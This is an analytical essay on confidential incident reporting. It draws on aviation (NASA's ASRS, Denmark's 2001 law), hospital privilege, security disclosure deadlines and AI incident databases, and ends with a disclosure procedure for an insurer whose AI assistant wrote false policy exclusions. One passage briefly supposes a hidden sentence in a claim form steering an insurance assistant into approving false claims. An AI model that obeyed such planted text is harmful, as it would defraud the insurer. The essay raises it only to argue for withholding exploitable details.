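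In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting mistakes. It soon realised that pilots wouldn't confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to receive the reports. The FAA still funds the programme but has promised not to ask for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over, with narrow exceptions for crimes and accidents.

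Anyone can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix the problem. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then cuts off the strip with the reporter's name and address, stamps it with the date and returns it as a receipt. It removes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original report.

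The receipt can protect the reporter from a penalty. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
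- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA can still investigate if it learns of the violation in another way, such as from a controller, so the protection is most valuable to a pilot who suspects that somebody else noticed. NASA leaves the names on reports of accidents and crimes and passes these reports to the FAA. It also sends the accident reports to accident investigators and the crime reports to the Justice Department. According to the FAA circular, nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management.

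The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in the whole of 2023. NASA has since put the volume at over 10,000 a month and the total at more than 2.3 million. By the end of 2023 the scheme had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2018 AOPA, a pilots' association, said the public could search about 7% of the reports received.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but an alert is sometimes enough to prompt a fix. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the markings met the standards but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

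NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, so the drop doesn't mean pilots had become more secretive.

Many airlines also run their own schemes, which may attract reports that pilots wouldn't send to a national body. NASA warns that a company may suppress reports that make it look bad, and that competitors learn nothing from reports that stay inside the company. Most airline schemes therefore support sharing their data with ASRS. American air traffic controllers have a similar arrangement, and *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that it produced far more reports than before, with more candid detail. An insurer could likewise keep its internal button and have the risk manager forward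 copies of the reports to an outside scheme.

### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark provides unusually good evidence because its aviation authority lost the power to keep reports confidential and later regained it. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the authority to reveal what reports contained. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information.

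In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting. Parliament asked the association to explain, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law. Pilots, controllers and other licence holders had to report safety problems and could be fined for failing to. Anyone who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of the report, unless the case involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) also lists gross negligence as an exception. The law exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offence to reveal them.

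| What people reported | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All events, from air traffic controllers | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
| Aircraft that came too close together, from controllers | 15 in a year | 40–50 in the first year |
| Flight problems, mainly from pilots | Not given | Over 75% more |

The first two rows come from GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. The third comes from ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at a conference.

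The rise from 15 to 980 exaggerates the effect of confidentiality. Both rows start at 15, which suggests that controllers had previously reported almost nothing except aircraft that came too close to each other, while the new rules also covered many smaller events. The second row is a fairer comparison because it counts the same kind of event in both years. Those reports roughly tripled, and it seems unlikely that such events became three times as common in Danish airspace within a year.

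Even this increase had several possible causes. Reporting became compulsory at the same time as it became confidential. The air traffic company also briefed its controllers, let them report by computer and set up a department with six investigators to answer them. The fall after 1997 is better evidence for confidentiality itself, because the change was mainly in who could read the reports. Dekker and Laursen describe reports elsewhere also falling sharply or stopping after courts threatened to expose the people who made them. Flight International cited the Dutch experience after police prosecuted three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol to argue that punishment teaches staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

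The Danish authority still publishes anonymous statistics, and in 2004 it began adding analysis and a description of what it had done in response. Reports helped it trace many runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. It started a campaign in autumn 2002. Incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The total number of reports stayed high throughout, so pilots probably hadn't just stopped reporting. However, there was no comparison group to show what the campaign contributed.

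### Legal privilege for hospital reports

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects organisations as well as individuals. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the government for this purpose, which compares cases from different hospitals and advises them. The material it receives is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it in court. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material can be fined.

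The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or information that the hospital collects separately, such as a report that state law requires. Courts have disagreed about which records it protects. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that patients could obtain records of adverse incidents that the state required hospitals to keep, even though the hospital had also placed them in its patient safety system. A hospital lawyer may therefore advise caution despite the federal law.

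In 2019, the inspector general of the federal health department found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent further harm. The 80% figure is encouraging, but it reflects the hospitals' own opinion rather than a measurement of harm.

A hospital could use this scheme today to report an AI system that invents a drug allergy in a patient's notes. The law also allows the hospital to share the protected report with the maker of an FDA-regulated product. But many AI note-taking tools aren't regulated as medical devices, and their developers aren't part of the scheme. If the hospital emails such a developer directly, the email may not be privileged. An insurer can't use the scheme for its claims letters because it isn't a healthcare provider.

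### Conditions that AI lacks

Pilots and controllers have licences, similar training and a long tradition of discussing mistakes. Pilots are also on board if the same mistake happens again. A claims handler who corrects an AI's sentence may not think of the correction as a safety matter, and most lawyers, recruiters or programmers wouldn't either.

Aviation also has one main regulator whose penalties reporters fear, so it can offer leniency in return for a report. No AI regulator can make the same offer to the insurer, which worries about losing its discount and its customers' trust. The main threat to the individual handler comes from the employer.

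Competition is also less of an obstacle to sharing in aviation. There are relatively few large airlines and aircraft makers, they share the same airspace, and a crash at one can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI developers and the companies that use their systems are far more numerous and varied, and may see a rival's failure as a sales opportunity. It is also harder to keep them anonymous than to keep a pilot anonymous among thousands who fly the same type of aircraft.

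These differences make a single scheme for all AI failures difficult, but schemes for particular industries could work. In insurance, for example, the supervisor could promise not to fine an insurer for an inadvertent false statement about cover if the insurer reports it within ten days, writes to the policyholders and pays what it owes. A separate body with no power over insurers would receive the reports and publish anonymous warnings. It would need specialists who understand both insurance policies and language models, much as NASA employs former pilots. The fixed discount in the insurer's contract would deal with the commercial risk that the supervisor can't remove.

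### What exists for AI in late 2026

FLARE-AI only delivers reports. Four other arrangements share information about AI failures and threats.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, operates the closest equivalent to a confidential scheme. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a site where companies can confidentially report tampering with models, malicious data, voice cloning and other attacks. The insurer's false exclusions don't fit this scheme well because nobody attacked the assistant.

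The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help a developer learn that a rival's model shares a weakness with its own. A deployment partner outside the forum would have to ask its developer to pass a report on, and couldn't easily find out whether the developer had done so.

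The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are public. Anyone can submit a case to the database, and human editors decide how to record it. The monitor mostly uses software to collect and group news reports, and in 2025 it was adding about 330 incident reports a month.

| Arrangement | Who can contribute | Who sees the result | Would it suit the insurer's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anyone with an incident to report | Members, without identifying details | Poorly, because it concentrates on attacks |
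| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Other members | Only through the developer |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The public | Yes, once there is a public account to cite |
| OECD monitor | Software collects news articles | The public | Only if the news covers it |

None of the four appears to publish how many of its reports come from companies that use AI, but the AI Incident Database does rank its contributors. Its lead editor has contributed 902 new incidents, anonymous users 156 and a former data editor 93. Some anonymous contributors may work for deployment partners, but people who search the news clearly supply most of the cases.

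Even good editors can't fill in details that a company keeps private. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who run the database, describes how often they are unsure about an incident's cause, how much harm it did or which technology was involved. They also have to decide how to count an error that the same system repeats, and they propose recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident. The insurer's 200 letters would then be one entry with many variants. A company that uses the system could supply the missing details, such as the model version and the number of people affected.

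Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, for a national American database to which companies would report directly. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could voluntarily report near misses and operational failures, such as the insurer's false exclusions.

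Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, objected that broad requirements would burden companies, collect information of little use and invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that taking part would help a company in court, because it could document that it had learned from others' incidents and made improvements. She is probably right about companies that act on what they read, but a company that ignored a warning would have created strong evidence against itself, so its lawyers might advise it not to take part. A legal privilege like the one hospitals have would address Thierer's concern about lawsuits more directly.

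### What disclosure deadlines did to repair times

Software security has a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. A researcher tells the company about a flaw privately but sets a date for making the details public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. In 2022 the team said companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

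The team had no comparison group without a deadline, so companies may have become faster for other reasons. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found stronger evidence that publicity matters. They compared flaws before and after disclosure and found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

The insurer can also use deadlines, as its contract does, for warning other customers rather than for repairs. A developer that needs four months to retrain a model can still tell customers within a week to check every exclusion against the policy.

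A company can also announce that a problem exists before publishing the details. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the 90-day deadline expires. This lets customers know to expect an update but gives attackers little information. Similarly, an insurer could announce that it has found errors in AI-drafted statements about cover and will publish the details on a given date.

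### Public bodies that publish disappointing trials

Governments have shown that users of AI can publish unfavourable results without disastrous consequences. In 2025 Britain's Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its late-2024 trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, for which it had 1,000 licences. Most users were satisfied, and the assistant helped with written summaries. But people who used it for data analysis in Excel worked more slowly and less accurately than those who didn't. People who used it for presentations made them faster, but the presentations were worse. The department did not find good evidence that its productivity had improved.

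A larger British government trial of the same product, published two months earlier, reported that civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimates. A buyer who saw only that figure would have thought much better of the product. Both results can be true, because people can save time on emails without their department getting more done.

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, tested whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the model's work 47% and the human work 81%. The public learned of this because a Senate committee asked. The model was Llama 2, which is now long out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Old evaluations like this one can mislead buyers,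 so each should state the model and date prominently.

These departments had less to lose than the insurer because they weren't advertising their efficiency to investors and neither result described a citizen who had lost money. But their reports are a useful template because they describe the tasks, the comparison and the product's successes as well as its failures. A reader needs these details to judge whether the same problem is likely elsewhere.

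### When publicity changes conduct

Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which disclosure seems to have improved safety or accuracy. One is a 2010 American law that required listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines not covered by the law. Injuries and safety citations fell by roughly a tenth at the listed companies' mines relative to the others, and labour productivity also fell slightly.

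The safety records had already been on a government website, so the companies revealed nothing new. The researchers think the change worked because it made investors and managers more aware of the records. For AI, this suggests that posting a failure in a database few customers read may achieve little. Putting the same information in the documents a buyer receives before signing could have a much greater effect.

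The other case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies and published the error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about seven months later and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

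| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, while the two unnamed ones still had high error rates. This is good evidence, but not proof, that publicity helped. The researchers hadn't chosen the companies at random, nobody knows how the unnamed two would have scored in the first audit, and the named companies knew which kind of test to prepare for. The researchers had also sent the companies their results before publishing them, as the carve-out in the insurer's contract requires.

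### What publication can cost

Publishing a weakness can show people how to exploit it. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) used data from 11 million computers to study attacks on flaws previously unknown to the public. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times. A few attackers were already using some of those flaws, so silence had not kept everyone safe, but publication gave the method to many more.

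The risk of copycats depends on the kind of failure. If a hidden sentence in a claim form can make the insurer's assistant approve a false claim, publishing the sentence would help fraudsters. A false exclusion gives them nothing to use, so copycats are no reason to keep it confidential.

Publication can also lead readers to blame the wrong organisation. Eight of the insurer's 60 confirmed errors came from its own outdated policy file, and an early article might have attributed all 60 to the model. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one.

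Readers may also treat a tentative finding as established. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post containing the claim that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". The insurer can reduce this risk by stating how many letters it checked and what it doesn't know, but it can't control how the press describes its findings.

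The fall in Danish reports after 1997 suggests a broader risk. A partner that publishes its own failure has chosen to accept the embarrassment. If a developer or authority publishes a partner's confidential report and names the partner, it may get a good article but lose many future reports. The reporter's identity should therefore stay protected by default, even when the fault becomes public.

### A decision procedure

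A partner reports every failure to the developer, and can decide what to share beyond that by asking how serious the failure is, whether other users are exposed, and whether a fix or workaround exists. A failure is serious if it has caused, or could easily cause, the kinds of harm that must be reported urgently under the insurer's contract.

If a failure has misled or harmed identifiable people, the partner should tell them what was wrong and how to put it right, regardless of the cause, the contract or the state of the repair. The partner should also stop or limit the use that causes the harm.

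The partner should find out who else is exposed. If the cause is a file or setting that only the partner has, a confidential report is normally enough. If the cause is unknown, the partner should assume others are exposed.

How much detail to share, and when, depends on how severe the failure is, whether a fix exists and whether the details would help someone cause harm.

| Failure | Fix or workaround? | What to do |
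|---|---|---|
| Minor, only this partner exposed | Either | Keep the report confidential; include it in anonymous statistics |
| Minor, others exposed | Yes | Send other users the fix; publish an anonymous summary within three months |
| Minor, others exposed | No | Warn other users privately; publish a summary if the fault persists after 90 days |
| Serious, others exposed, details can't be exploited | Yes | Warn other users within 24 hours; publish the fault and the fix within 30 days |
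| Serious, others exposed, details can't be exploited | No | Warn other users within 24 hours and advise them to stop the affected use; publish as soon as private warnings can't reach everyone |
| Serious, others exposed, details could be exploited | Yes | Distribute the fix privately, then publish once most users have had time to install it |
| Serious, others exposed, details could be exploited | No | Tell the developer, authorities and exposed users how to protect themselves; withhold the method for up to 90 days |

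If attackers already use a weakness, secrecy protects fewer people, so the partner should publish protective advice sooner, though it may still leave out the exact method of attack. The time limits are judgments, and a hospital with a life-threatening fault would need much shorter ones. Any legal duty to report takes priority over the table.

The risk manager should apply the procedure. When two rows seem to fit, it is safer to choose the one that warns more users, because an unnecessary private warning usually takes them only an hour or two to check.

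### The insurer's decision

The insurer's false exclusions are serious because policyholders have given up valid claims. Other insurers may be exposed because they use the same model and may also use the instruction that, combined with it, produced most of the confirmed errors. They can work around the problem by removing that instruction, and the details wouldn't help an attacker. The insurer should ask the developer to warn the ten other insurers within 24 hours, and use its carve-out to warn them itself if the developer doesn't.

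A public account should follow within 30 days. It can give the 0.5% error rate, the model version, the instruction and a simple test, without any claim files. The contract gives the developer 14 days to comment, so the insurer has to send the developer a draft by about day 16. If the insurer prefers not to be named, the developer or an industry body can publish the same facts. The eight errors from the old policy file don't need a public warning unless other insurers bought the file from the same supplier.

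None of this delays the letters to policyholders. Suppose the fault has lasted six months. At 50 a month, 300 people have given up claims worth $600,000. Each should get a plain letter such as:

> On 3 March we told you that your policy does not cover damage from slow leaks. That was wrong. Your policy does cover it. We have reopened your claim and you do not need to apply again. Please send us any repair bills you have. If you have already lost documents because of our mistake, call us and we will help.

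The insurer should extend any deadline that passed while the policyholder believed the false letter. People whose letters cited a false exclusion but who were paid anyway need only a short correction, in case they rely on the exclusion next time. Letters that a handler fixed before posting need no correction. Staff reports cover too few of the bad letters to identify everyone who needs a correction, so the insurer has to search every letter sent since the faulty instruction was added.

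These letters will probably end the insurer's secrecy whatever it decides about publication. If each of the 300 recipients has only a 1% chance of contacting a journalist or posting the letter online, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. A confidential report to the developer then adds almost nothing to the risk of exposure. If exposure costs $1 million when the insurer has reported the fault and $1.5 million when it has hidden it from the developer, the expected costs are:

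Staying quiet towards the developer: 0.95 × $1,500,000 = $1,425,000

Reporting: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + $35,000 = $985,000

Reporting is $440,000 cheaper. But an insurer that considered only its own costs would rather not write to the policyholders at all, because complete secrecy has an expected cost of only $225,000 and lets it keep the $600,000. The decision to send the letters therefore can't depend on the insurer's own costs.
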